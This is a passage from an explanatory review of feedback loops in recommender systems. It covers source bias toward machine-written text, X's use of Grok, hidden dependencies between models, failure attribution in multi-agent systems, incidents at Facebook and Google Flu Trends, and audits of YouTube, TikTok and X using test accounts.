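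Language models also write many of the items that recommenders rank. In *Neural Retrievers Are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) reported that retrievers, the models that find texts to match a search query, ranked machine-written text above human-written text with the same meaning, an effect called source bias.

Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Escalation of Source Bias*, looked for it in recommenders. They had four language models rewrite the descriptions of health, beauty and sports products, so that each product had a human and a machine version. Annotators who compared the two versions did not find the rewritten ones better. The researchers then trained four recommenders on human-written descriptions and tested them on a mixture. Their measure was

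relative difference = 100% × 2(H − M) / (H + M)

where H and M are the scores for how well the recommender ranked human and machine versions. A negative number means that it favoured machine text. For example, one recommender scored 41.2 on human descriptions of health products and 48.7 on ChatGPT's, a relative difference of −17%. The result was negative in 85 of the 88 combinations of recommender, text-reading component, product category and language model that they report.

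To add a feedback loop, Zhou and colleagues simulated users' clicks and retrained the recommenders on them ten times. A simulated user clicked on a relevant product only after looking at it, and the chance of looking at position k was

(1/k)^η

With η = 1, users look at the tenth product 10% of the time. With η = 10, they look at the second product 0.1% of the time. The researchers also set η to infinity, so that users saw only the first product. The table shows averages across the three product categories for descriptions written by ChatGPT.

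| Recommender | Before the loop | After ten rounds, η = 1 | After ten rounds, only first place seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT4Rec | −28% | −33% | −107% |
| SASRec | −36% | −25% | −128% |
| GRU4Rec | −29% | −3% | −120% |
| LRURec | −9% | −14% | −112% |

A relative difference of −120% means that machine text scores four times as high as human text. When users look only at the top item, a small initial preference determines almost every click, and training the next model on those clicks strengthens the preference.

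When users look further down the list, bias does not clearly grow. Two of the recommenders ended with more bias than in the test before the loop, and two ended with less. This comparison is rough because the tests before and after the loop used different histories, and the results for η = 1 varied considerably between runs. Still, the sharp increase in bias depends on the top-item-only setting, which Zhou and colleagues used for their main results.

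Their other finding is less sensitive to this choice. Without retraining the recommenders, they replaced the descriptions of some products in each user's history with machine-written versions. The larger the share they replaced, the more the recommenders favoured products with machine-written descriptions. A system that reads descriptions of what someone clicked on can therefore shift towards machine-written text before engineers update the model.

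### When source bias fails to appear

Newer work suggests that source bias comes from certain kinds of training, not from neural networks in general. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. They compared the shares of human-written and machine-written passages in the top five results, giving more weight to higher ranks.

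Five of the retrievers were trained mainly on examples that people had labelled as relevant to a query, and all five favoured machine-written text on all 14 datasets. The other eight gave mixed results. BCE, a general-purpose model, mostly favoured human-written text, sometimes strongly. SimCSE, which was trained without relevance labels, favoured human-written text on 13 of the 14 datasets.

The researchers then trained SimCSE on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with labelled answers. After training, it favoured machine text on 13 datasets and was neutral on the remaining one. Two other retrievers moved towards machine text after the same training. Comparing the same model before and after training gives much stronger evidence about the cause than comparing different retrievers.

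Huang and colleagues propose that retrievers learn a shortcut from the relevance labels used to train them. Passages labelled relevant in MS MARCO tend to be more predictable to a language model and to use slightly more specific words than the rest of the collection. Machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to score these qualities highly will also score machine text highly.

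These two qualities explain very little by themselves. Across 57.6 million query-passage pairs, more predictable passages tended to get higher ranking scores, but the correlation between a passage's perplexity (which is lower for more predictable text) and its ranking score was only between −0.02 and −0.03. Perplexity therefore accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores. The retrievers must also be using other differences. Length is not the main one, because the preference remained when the researchers made the machine-generated passages longer.

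Older search methods, which match keywords instead of using a neural network, don't show a consistent preference either, according to earlier results cited in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

A platform therefore can't assume either way whether its recommender has source bias. Clicks play much the same role in a recommender as relevance labels do in a retriever, so a recommender could learn the same shortcut if people click more on fluent descriptions. This is an inference that these experiments didn't test. A platform could check for source bias by rewriting a random sample of descriptions and seeing whether their scores change.

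### Teacher models that label the data

In industrial systems, a large model is often too slow to rank items while a user waits. Engineers can instead use it as the teacher in distillation, usually training the smaller student on real clicks as well as on the teacher's labels. If the teacher's labels have weight w and the clicks have weight 1 − w, then with the usual loss functions the student's best prediction for an item is

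w × teacher's prediction + (1 − w) × real click rate

Suppose users click on a video 10% of the time but the teacher predicts 20%. If the clicks and the teacher's predictions have equal weight in training, the student learns to predict 15%. Collecting more clicks doesn't reduce this error, because the weights don't depend on the number of examples. If the system has never shown the video, there are no clicks to learn from, so the student also predicts 20%.

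That last case is also the reason for using a teacher. The teacher gives the student some information about items missing from the log, so a good teacher can weaken the feedback loop by getting the student to recommend items that would otherwise never be shown. A teacher that underrates those items strengthens the loop, because the student doesn't show them and retraining the teacher on the student's log would not correct the error.

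Kuaishou's reward model for advertisements supplies labels to a downstream model, while LinkedIn's small language model supplies profile summaries that the ranker uses as input. The companies' papers document these connections. The claim that errors build up through them over successive versions is inferred from the systems' design and from experiments elsewhere.

More such connections are likely. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, said on the company's earnings call for the fourth quarter of 2025 that Meta was "working on merging LLMs with the recommendation systems" behind Facebook, Instagram, Threads and its advertising (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026, *A Code-Level Audit of X*).

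### X's ranking with Grok

X has published more than most platforms about its use of a language model. The model, xAI's Grok, appears in X's code in two quite different roles.

In the first role, Grok reads posts and labels them. Bekavac and Mayer examined the code X released in September 2025. The system gathered about 1,700 posts for each request, used a separate model to predict 15 kinds of engagement, and ranked the posts by a weighted sum of those predictions. When switched on, the Grok component attached 13 labels to each post, including whether it was spam, violent or low quality, and a score for "slop". Four filters used these labels to remove posts, and some labels also went into the ranking model.

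One label recorded whether a post leaned politically left or right. According to a comment in the code, the label is used only for metrics and doesn't affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this.

The Grok component is off by default in the published code, and X hasn't released the settings it uses in practice. The release also doesn't include Grok's instructions or define "spam" or "slop". Grok labels each post once and the system stores the result, so a mistaken label would apply to the post in every user's feed.

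The second role is that of the ranking model itself. According to Social Media Today, X's owner Elon Musk announced in October 2025 that Grok would "literally read every post and watch every video", and later said that the feed had been "purely AI" driven since November. In January 2026, X published the code of a new system, which Bekavac and Mayer did not audit.

X (2026) describes a "Grok-based transformer" in the documentation for that system, as updated in May 2026. The model estimates the probability that a user will take each of 15 actions, such as liking, replying, blocking the author or reporting the post. As on LinkedIn, a post's score is a weighted sum of these probabilities, with negative weights for actions like blocking. The system then lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly. X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature and that the model works from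 the user's engagement history.

As published, X's "Grok-based" ranking model has a language model's architecture but learns from users' behaviour, as other recommenders do. According to *Phoenix*, X's documentation for the model, the core design comes from Grok-1, a language model that xAI had released openly. The inputs are numerical codes for the user, the posts, their authors, the user's past actions and the part of the app where those actions happened. They don't include the text of the posts. X describes the published code as representative of its internal model apart from some changes for scale. A separate service called Grox analyses what posts contain, for purposes such as detecting spam and sorting posts into categories.

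The Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* quotes researcher Gregor Wiedemann, who thinks the new code is less transparent than it first appears. Earlier versions contained visible rules that singled out Musk's posts. If the new ranker had a similar preference, it could be in the numbers the model had learned, and reading the code wouldn't reveal it.

The documents establish an ordinary feedback loop, in which the ranker learns from engagement with posts that it selected. A longer loop through Grok is plausible but unproven. If Grok wrongly labels a kind of post as spam and a filter removes those posts, they get no engagement, so the ranker has no data showing that people would have liked them. Posts on X may also influence Grok, since Musk asked users in June 2025 to reply with "divisive facts" for training it. A post could therefore help shape the model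 that later labels similar posts. Each link has some support in X's code or Musk's statements, but neither source shows the whole cycle operating or how large its effect would be.

The European Commission is investigating Grok's use in the EU and could ask for some of the missing evidence. The most useful would be the production settings, a dated record of Grok's labels and a list of its training data. X could also run a direct test by letting through a small random share of the posts that Grok labels as low quality, then comparing their engagement with that of similar unlabelled posts.

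## Engineering studies and incidents: why faults in linked models are hard to trace

If X's feed began to bury good posts, the fault could lie in Grok's labels, in the filters that use them, in the ranker or in engagement data collected months earlier. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described this kind of problem in 2015. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* argues that machine learning systems are quick to build but expensive to maintain, partly because models come to depend on one another in ways nobody has written down. The paper draws on experience with live systems and reports no measurements, so it explains how faults spread but not how often they do.

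### How models come to depend on one another

A model learns how much weight to give each input in light of all the others. Sculley and colleagues call this entanglement, or "changing anything changes everything". Suppose a video site's ranker uses a video's view count and the share of viewers who finish it, and engineers stop counting views shorter than ten seconds. The new view count is a better measure of whether people liked the video, so after retraining the ranker gives less weight to the finishing rate. Someone who notices this shift might look for a fault in the finishing rate, which nobody changed.

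In a correction cascade, one model learns to adjust the output of another. A music service might build a children's recommender that corrects its main one, then a bedtime recommender that corrects the children's one. Improving the main model can then make the other two worse. Sculley and colleagues warn of an "improvement deadlock", in which making any single model more accurate harms the system as a whole.

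Some dependencies are unknown to the people who maintain the upstream model. If a ranker writes its predicted viewing times to a shared log, another team, known as an undeclared consumer, may use them to choose which videos to send notifications about. When the ranking team switches from seconds to minutes, the notification system chooses the wrong videos, and the ranking team has no reason to check it.

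Even a declared input can be unstable, meaning that its behaviour changes over time. For example, if LinkedIn replaced the language model that summarises members' profiles for its ranker, the summaries could change overnight even though the profiles had not.

Sculley and colleagues also distinguish direct feedback loops, like the one in the two-song example, from hidden ones, in which two systems influence each other through the outside world. In their example of a hidden loop, one system chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews beside them. Better reviews may lead people to click on more products, and the product model then learns from those clicks as if the products had become more appealing. Both kinds are harder to detect when they act gradually, for instance because engineers rarely update the models.

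### When the fix looks like the fault

An upstream error can stay hidden because the downstream model has learned to compensate for it. Suppose an upstream model overstates the chance of a click by 20%. A downstream model that trains on real clicks learns to divide the upstream prediction by 1.2. The table uses the example of an advertisement that people actually click on 10% of the time.

| Stage | Upstream prediction | Downstream prediction |
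|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 12% | 10% |
| Just after engineers fix the upstream model | 10% | 8.3% |
| After the downstream model retrains | 10% | 10% |

The fix makes the downstream prediction 17% too low. An engineer looking for the cause would find one recent change, the upstream fix. Undoing it would restore the correct prediction, so the fix would seem to be the fault. The numbers are invented, but Sculley and colleagues describe the general case, in which silently correcting a miscalibrated input causes sudden trouble for the model that uses it.

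If every prediction falls by the same proportion, the items keep their order, so a feed sorted by those predictions looks normal. But an auction that compares these advertisements with others is affected. If an advertiser pays $1 per click and each showing is worth 10 cents, the system now values a showing at 8.3 cents and shows a rival advertisement worth 9 cents instead. The undervalued advertisement gets fewer showings, so the downstream model also has less new data for relearning the correct scale.

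### Assigning blame among three models

In conventional software, engineers can often find a fault by checking each part in turn. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) gives the example of a tax program that computes income, then deductions, then prints a return. Each stage has a specified correct output, so if the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the fault is in the income component. Machine-learned components have no such specification, and engineers expect each of them to be wrong some of the time.

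*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in a system that captions photographs. A visual detector lists words for what it detects, a language model turns them into 500 possible captions without access to the image, and a reranker picks the caption that best fits the image. One caption described a blender sitting on top of a cake, although there was no blender in the photograph. All three components contributed to the mistake. The detector had listed "blender" with a low score, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence.

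Nushi and colleagues tested which model most needed improvement, using 1,000 photographs. They paid online workers to correct each model's output by hand, fed the corrections back into the system and asked people to judge the new captions.

| Output corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

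Correcting the reranker helped more than correcting the detector, which the system's designers had expected to matter most. The method measures how much a better component would improve the system, which is more useful to an engineer than a count of each component's mistakes.

Some corrections made captions worse. One photograph showed a teddy bear wearing glasses, and the system described a teddy bear on top of a computer. When workers removed the non-existent computer from the detector's list and raised the scores of the objects actually present, the new caption included a person wearing glasses, apparently because the language model assigned too low a probability to a bear wearing them. Across all the photographs, correcting only the detector's objects gave 69.1% satisfactory captions, slightly more than correcting both its objects and its activities. That difference is small enough to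 be chance, but some individual captions clearly got worse.

The full set of corrections cost $1,850, which a large platform could easily afford, but the method is harder to apply to a recommender. It requires outputs that people can read and correct, and recommenders often pass along lists of numbers with no obvious meaning. A worker can see that a photograph contains no blender but can't tell which song a stranger would enjoy. Nushi and colleagues also limited the method to systems without loops.

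### Improvements that survive retraining as faults

In the click example, retraining the downstream model solved the problem. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, showed that this doesn't always work. They define a self-defeating improvement as a change that makes an upstream model better by its own test but makes a downstream model worse, even after the downstream model retrains. To explain how this can happen, they divide the downstream model's error, beyond the unavoidable minimum, into three parts:

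excess error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

- Upstream error comes from information that the upstream model fails to supply. Suppose a shop improves an image model's ability to tell shoes from bags. If the new version represents all shoes almost identically, a shoe recommender that depends on it gets worse.
- Approximation error arises when the downstream model is too simple to use what it receives. A model that can only draw straight boundaries between items may do worse if more accurate inputs require a curved one.
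- Estimation error arises when the downstream model could use the new inputs but has too little training data to learn how.

A downstream model that combines two upstream models can also perform worse when the upstream models become too similar. Wu and colleagues suggest that this could happen in advertising, where one model predicts clicks and another predicts purchases. Because a purchase requires a click, the two models' predictions may be correlated. A new click model may be more accurate by itself but add less to the combination if its predictions nearly match the purchase model's.

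The experiment used a system of the kind found in self-driving cars. An upstream model estimates depth from a pair of camera images, and downstream models use its estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. The researchers changed how they trained the depth model, which reduced its test error from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained the detectors, but precision in detecting cars fell from 39.91 to 38.75 on a 100-point scale with one type of detector, and from 33.64 to 32.78 with another.

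The new depth model had a lower average error and was more accurate for nearby objects, but it was less accurate for distant ones. This mattered for detecting cars because most of them were far away. Drops of about one point could partly reflect chance variation between training runs.

The drop for pedestrians was larger for one detector, whose score fell from 34.42 to 27.64. This drop is more surprising because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new depth estimates were better. Wu and colleagues suspected that noisier data on distant pedestrians had interfered with the detector's training. When they trained both types of detector only on nearby pedestrians, the improved depth model raised one score from 30.53 to 34.20 and the other from 44.10 to 46.14. Their explanation of the pedestrian result is therefore better supported than their explanation of the car result.

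An engineer who checked only the depth model's accuracy within 20 metres would have found an improvement and looked for the fault elsewhere. The same could happen in a recommender if a new profile model described most members better but did worse on new members, whose recommendations depend most on it.

### How well faults can be located now

Researchers have recently tried using language models to find faults. Much of this work concerns multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents share a task. For instance, one agent might plan while another browses the web. Each agent works from other agents' outputs, as in a chain of recommender models.

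Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 LLM multi-agent systems. Three experts read the logs and identified the responsible agent and the decisive error, the earliest step where a correction would have made the task succeed. This took them 84 hours in total, nearly half an hour per log, and each expert was unsure about 15–30% of the labels.

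GPT-4o then attempted the same task in three ways. It named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once, compared with 21% for random guessing. It was best at finding the decisive step when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, but even then it was right in only 14.2% of cases, barely better than the 12% for random guessing. These figures are averages over two kinds of system, with and without access to the correct answer to the original task.

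Results improved considerably in 2026. The table shows accuracy without access to the correct answer. The first group covers systems assembled by an algorithm, with logs of at most ten steps. The second covers a single hand-designed system, with logs of up to 130 steps.

| Method and model | Right step, short logs | Right agent, short logs | Right step, long logs | Right agent, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
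| Whole log, GPT-4o (2025) | 13.5% | 51.1% | 3.5% | 53.4% |
| Whole log, Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 46.4% | 67.2% | 22.4% | 50.0% |
| Influence graph, Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 55.2% | 71.2% | 29.3% | 63.8% |
| Error propagation, GPT-4o (2026) | 50.0% | 66.7% | 32.8% | 74.1% |

The two rows for Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, come from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026). Most of the gain in finding the step that caused the failure came from using a newer model to read the log. The researchers gained another 9 points on the short logs by having the model graph which steps reused earlier output, then follow the graph backwards from the failure.

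Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, achieved similar results with the older GPT-4o. Their method traces how errors pass between steps and looks for agents stuck in repetitive exchanges. It selects up to four suspect steps, then asks the model whether correcting each one would have made the task succeed. With three other models, accuracy on the short logs fell to about 40%, so the method may suit GPT-4o better than other models. On the long logs, it found the right step in 19 of 58 cases, compared with 17 for Bakish and colleagues.

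Even the best method misses the decisive step in two-thirds of the long logs. Some failures may have no single decisive step. *DCFA* (2026) considers failures in which several errors contribute and correcting any one of them would not be enough. It defines the decisive error as the one whose correction would reduce the failure most. The cause may also lie outside the agents' messages. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and other records and found that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system.

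A different approach is to look for patterns across many failures. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, alter a system's inputs in ways that should not change its answers much, such as adding fog to a photograph. They record which components then behave inconsistently. Each component's score is

failure contribution = system failures in which the component deviated / all system failures

If the system fails 100 times, with component A deviating in 80 of those failures and component B in 40, their scores are 0.8 and 0.4. Dividing each score by the sum of the scores, 1.2, assigns A two-thirds of the blame and B one-third.

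Chowdhury and D'Souza argue that blaming the first component to fail a check can be misleading, because a subtle error further upstream may have passed an incomplete check. Their statistics don't fully solve this problem, since B still gets a third of the blame even if it deviated only because A gave it bad input. The researchers acknowledge that their records show which components deviate together but don't establish causes.

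They tested SETA on a railway inspection system, in which a detector finds objects near the track and other models read signs and signals. SETA assigned the most blame to the detector under all ten kinds of image distortion for which they list results. This is plausible, but the test had no known fault, so it doesn't show that SETA assigned the blame correctly. In a simpler test with three independent image classifiers, SETA estimated each model's accuracy to within 2 percentage points. It misidentified the least accurate model, but the two weakest differed by only 0.16 percentage points.

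### Why a training loop is harder than a single run

All these methods start with a record of what each component did in a particular run, but the evidence of a fault in a training loop is spread over months of data and many versions of each model. A ranker that updates daily, as LinkedIn's does, goes through about 180 versions in six months, and each learns from user behaviour that earlier versions influenced.

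The original fault may also be gone by the time anyone notices its effects. Sculley and colleagues describe an input that a system logged incorrectly for a few days. Engineers can correct the logging, but the bad records stay in the training data unless someone removes them. Inspecting the data may not reveal the problem either, because a model can pass on a trait through data that look harmless, an effect called subliminal learning.

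Testing for a decisive error would be harder still. To find out whether a faulty label in January caused bad recommendations in June, engineers would have to correct the label, retrain every later version and determine how users would have responded to the different feeds. They can repeat the training if they kept the data and code, but they can't observe those responses.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *OOM-RL II*, describe this difficulty in a live stock-trading system that they followed for a year. The system did poorly in spring 2026 and then recovered. The records could not support the explanation that a fixed model had struggled in an unfavourable market, because the code and settings had changed during the bad period and nobody had kept a complete record of which version produced each recommendation. People had also replaced some recommended stocks before trading, much as a recommender's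 users choose for themselves what to click.

Liu and Chen distinguish between knowing what happened, which version was responsible, and why. Companies can start keeping better records of versions and data before a fault occurs, and these would identify the version responsible. The records alone would not show what a different version would have done.

### Facebook's ranking fault

In October 2021, Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. The system was supposed to show posts that outside fact-checkers had reviewed to fewer people, but views of them rose by as much as 30% worldwide, according to an internal report described in *Facebook News Feed bug mistakenly elevates misinformation, Russian state media* (Heath, 2022).

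The engineers could not find the cause of the surge, which faded after a few weeks and then flared up repeatedly until they fixed the ranking problem on 11 March 2022 (The Jakarta Post, 2022). Protocol's *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022) dates the bug to 2019, two years before anyone noticed its effects. A search limited to recent changes would have missed a bug that old, and intermittent faults are harder to reproduce.

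According to the internal report, up to half of all News Feed views were potentially at risk, but a company spokesperson told reporters that the bug affected "only a very small number of views". Both statements could be true, because a view at risk is not necessarily a view of a harmful post. For example, if posts marked for demotion normally received 1% of views, a 30% increase would bring them to 1.3%. Neither statement gives the number of extra times people saw misinformation.

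The reported fault was in the link between fact-checking and ranking. Fact-checkers identified posts, but the ranking software did not demote them as intended. This is not a feedback loop, because it doesn't require the ranker to learn from its own results. A loop could have followed if people engaged with those posts and later versions of the ranker learned to favour similar ones. Facebook could test this by retraining a ranker without the engagement from the affected posts and comparing its rankings with those of the deployed version.

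### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used counts of certain Google searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Its developers had chosen the search terms from 50 million candidates to match reports from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that the tool was predicting more than double the CDC's figure.

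According to *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), Google Flu Trends' estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. Their average error was about 56% larger than that of a simple projection from earlier CDC reports. Media coverage of flu may have prompted healthy people to search for symptoms, but the researchers doubted that a temporary panic could explain errors lasting more than two years.

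They considered changes to Google's search engine a more likely cause. In June 2011, Google reported that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, so someone looking up flu might see a suggestion to search for treatments. In February 2012, it reported that searches for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough" were returning possible diagnoses. Both changes could increase flu-related searches without any increase in flu. Google Flu Trends treated the relationship between searches and illness as fixed, so the additional searches would raise its estimate of how many people were ill.

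The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the tool's errors, as expected if the new features caused the errors. But the researchers could not rerun the model because Google had never published its 45 search terms. Google had also chosen those terms from so many candidates, to fit only 1,152 data points, that there was a risk of chance matches. An earlier version had missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, before either search feature appeared. Comparing searches by people who did and did not receive the suggestions would have given much stronger evidence.

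Google's search suggestions can form a feedback loop. They usually reflect what other people have searched for, so a popular search can become a suggestion and then become more popular. Google Flu Trends used searches affected by this loop but wasn't part of it, because its estimates did not determine the suggestions. Google ran essentially the same Flu Trends model from 2009 until it announced changes in October 2013. In Sculley and colleagues' terms, the searches were an unstable input. The CDC's independent figures revealed errors in the Flu Trends estimates, but a recommender has no comparable count of what its users would have chosen without it.

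## Observation of live platforms: test accounts and records of real users

Outside researchers can rarely inspect a platform's ranking software, let alone retrain it, but they can use test accounts and records of real users to observe what it shows.

One way to observe a live platform is to use test accounts, also known as sock puppets, which are accounts or browsers run by software. A script gives each one a history, for example by playing 100 videos from conservative news channels, and then records what the platform recommends. If two accounts differ only in their scripted histories and get consistently different recommendations, the histories are the likely reason.

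The other method is to collect records of real users. These come from a platform's own logs, from browser extensions that volunteers install, or from market-research panels whose members let a company track their browsing. All of these records show what people chose, and some also show what the platform offered.

Neither design can test all four claims that "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" combine.

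| Claim | Test accounts | Records of real users |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's consumption narrows | Show whether recommendations narrow for a scripted viewer | Show whether consumption narrows, but not why |
| Different people's consumption becomes more alike | Allow comparisons only between scripts | Allow comparisons between millions of people |
| People see fewer opposing views | Show which views the platform offers | Show which views people met, if the content has political labels |
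| Attitudes change | No test, since a script has no attitudes | Need repeated surveys as well, and still leave the cause open |

### YouTube browsers that always follow the recommendation

Many early audits of YouTube started from a video and followed its recommendations without a watch history. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* (2022) identifies this as a common weakness, because such audits can't measure personalisation.

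Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, trained 100,000 automated browsers to fix this. They estimated each video's political slant from the people who had shared it on Twitter. If those people followed R well-known figures on the right and L on the left, then

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

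A video whose sharers followed 30 figures on the right and 10 on the left scores 0.5. The researchers called videos above 0.6 "very right" and those below −0.6 "very left". Each browser watched 100 videos from one of five slant categories, for 30 seconds each. The researchers recorded the homepage each browser was then shown, and had the browser follow the top "up next" recommendation 20 times in a row.

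The homepages largely matched the browsers' histories. The first recommendation was very left for 58% of the very-left browsers and very right for 65.5% of the very-right ones. Among the first eight recommendations, those shares fell to 34% and 48%. Any filter bubble was only partial, since 23% of the first eight videos for very-left browsers leaned right and 14% of those for very-right browsers leaned left.

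The evidence of drift is weaker. By the end of the trail, very-right browsers were getting 37% more very-right recommendations than at the start, while very-left browsers saw no comparable rise. The recommended videos that matched a browser's leaning hardly became more extreme. Their average slant moved from 0.77 to 0.79 on the right and from −0.75 to −0.79 on the left.

Haroon and colleagues were more concerned about channels that earlier researchers had classed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic. These supplied 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth, and 36% of browsers encountered at least one of them. That 36% is close to what chance would produce. If 2% of recommendations came from such channels and were scattered at random, about a third of 20-video trails would include at least one. The doubling between the first and tenth steps is better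 evidence that following recommendations leads toward these channels.

They also reported a right-wing bias. Browsers trained on centrist videos got right or very-right videos as their first recommendation 44% of the time, and moderate videos 30% of the time. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, an audit from the same year that used 360 accounts, reached the opposite conclusion. The two audits used different political categories, and whether a platform appears to lean left or right depends on where the researchers put the centre. The drift within each study is therefore easier to interpret than the lean.

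### Bots that start with a real person's history

Because no real viewer accepts every recommendation, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) compared bots with real people in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They had desktop browsing records from a US panel of 87,988 people, covering October 2021 to December 2022. From these they took 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each, 93 of them from people whose news viewing was mostly far right.

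Four bots, each logged in to its own Google account, played the first 60 videos of the same history. One bot then continued with the 60 videos that the person had really watched next. The other three followed a rule: always the top video in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar, or a random one from the homepage. The researchers measured

gap = slant of what the person watched − slant of what the rule-following bot watched

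A positive gap means the person's own viewing was further to the right. The estimated gap was 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for the random sidebar and 0.047 for the homepage, on a scale where the standard deviation across videos is 0.08. The gap widened by 0.002 to 0.003 for each far-right video in the first half of the history, so 30 more such videos would add roughly one standard deviation. The four bots hardly differed for centrist viewers. A smaller test with far-left histories gave similar results.

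Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mostly determine what they watch, and that the recommender, if anything, has a moderating effect. Haroon and colleagues' homepage figures are compatible with this. A line relating the slant of the recommendations to the slant of the training videos had a slope of 0.58 for the first recommendation and 0.36 for the first eight. The slope would have been 1 if the recommendations had been as slanted as the training videos.

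The person's history from 2021 and 2022 already reflects YouTube's recommendations, so the experiment compares relying entirely on recommendations with the person's actual mixture of recommendations, searches and subscriptions. It doesn't show what the person would have watched if YouTube had recommended nothing. A rule-following bot also chooses differently from a partisan. If one of 30 sidebar videos is far right, a bot choosing at random will pick it one time in 30 on average, while a committed viewer may pick it every time.

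A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube stops recommending videos that match an old interest. Bots with far-right viewing histories switched to watching videos from a centrist's history. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 centrist videos, whether the bot had previously watched 30 or 120 far-right ones. The homepage changed more slowly, especially for bots with long far-right histories, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones. This suggests that the feedback loop for an individual viewer weakens fairly quickly once the viewer stops watching such videos. The findings apply to YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its recommender to reduce borderline content, and nobody can now test the earlier version.

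### TikTok and X since 2024

TikTok's "For You" feed consists almost entirely of recommendations, so a user has less control over it than over a YouTube session. The most elaborate audit of the feed so far is *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026). Every week for 27 weeks, the researchers set up 21 new accounts on separate phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts played up to 400 videos from either Democratic-aligned or Republican-aligned channels over one day, then played whatever the feed offered for six days. Of 567 runs, 323 succeeded, yielding about 284,000 recommendations.

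Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content that favoured their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the other side, mostly attacks. Anti-Democratic videos reached Democratic accounts at a rate of 14.2%, while anti-Republican videos reached Republican accounts at a rate of 5.8%. Videos praising the other party were about equally rare in both groups (2.9% and 2.3%).

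To see whether popularity could explain this, the researchers built 48 models that predicted recommendations from public metrics such as likes, comments and follower counts. The real skew was considerably larger than the models predicted, which rules out a simple popularity effect. However, eight of the 12 Democratic channels used to train the test accounts belonged to office holders, whereas the Republican ones were more often independent creators. If TikTok treats people who watch politicians differently from people who watch independent creators, some of the gap would come from that. The researchers could also classify only the 26% of recommendations that had English transcripts.

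The trend across the campaign is easy to confuse with the trend within each account's week. Accounts created later in the campaign received more content from their own side than accounts created earlier. Each account lasted a week, so a feedback loop within an account can't have caused this, though the approaching election or the behaviour of TikTok's other users might have. Within each week, political content surged after the training day and then declined, even though the accounts watched everything they were shown. It stayed above the level for untrained accounts.

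*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) used more selective test accounts. A language model, GPT-4.1, checked each video's description and soundtrack against the account's assigned topic and stance. The account watched, liked and bookmarked videos that matched and skipped the rest. The audit ran 68 accounts for up to 16 days and covered US politics, vaccination, climate change, the flat-earth theory and, for comparison, cooking.

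The feed adapted more strongly to cooking than to any of the contested topics except US politics. For climate change and vaccination, it moved accounts towards neutral videos rather than more polarised ones. Accounts generally received videos that agreed with their assigned stance, but in US politics the feed also drifted over time towards videos opposed to the political right, the reverse of what Ibrahim and colleagues had found. The audit used eight accounts for each combination of topic and stance, split between two set-ups, so it is better at detecting large patterns like these than at measuring them.

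Videos attacking the party in power may have been more plentiful, which could explain the reversal. Democrats held the White House during the 2024 audit, and Republicans held it during the later one, in September 2025 and January 2026. Pecher and colleagues suggest that national events played a part, but neither audit tested this.

Results also depend on how an account signals its interests. In the pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts that only watched partisan videos didn't get meaningfully political recommendations. The researchers then chose channels from each side and had their 25 accounts actively search for them. An audit may therefore find no personalisation because its accounts signalled their interests too weakly.

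On X, about half of the default feed comes from accounts that the user doesn't follow. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, studied that half with 120 accounts during the six weeks around the 2024 US election. Thirty accounts followed left-leaning media and politicians, 30 followed right-leaning ones, 30 followed a balance and 30 followed nobody. For each author whom X recommended, the researchers compared the author's appearances per 1,000 posts, counting posts near the top of the feed more heavily:

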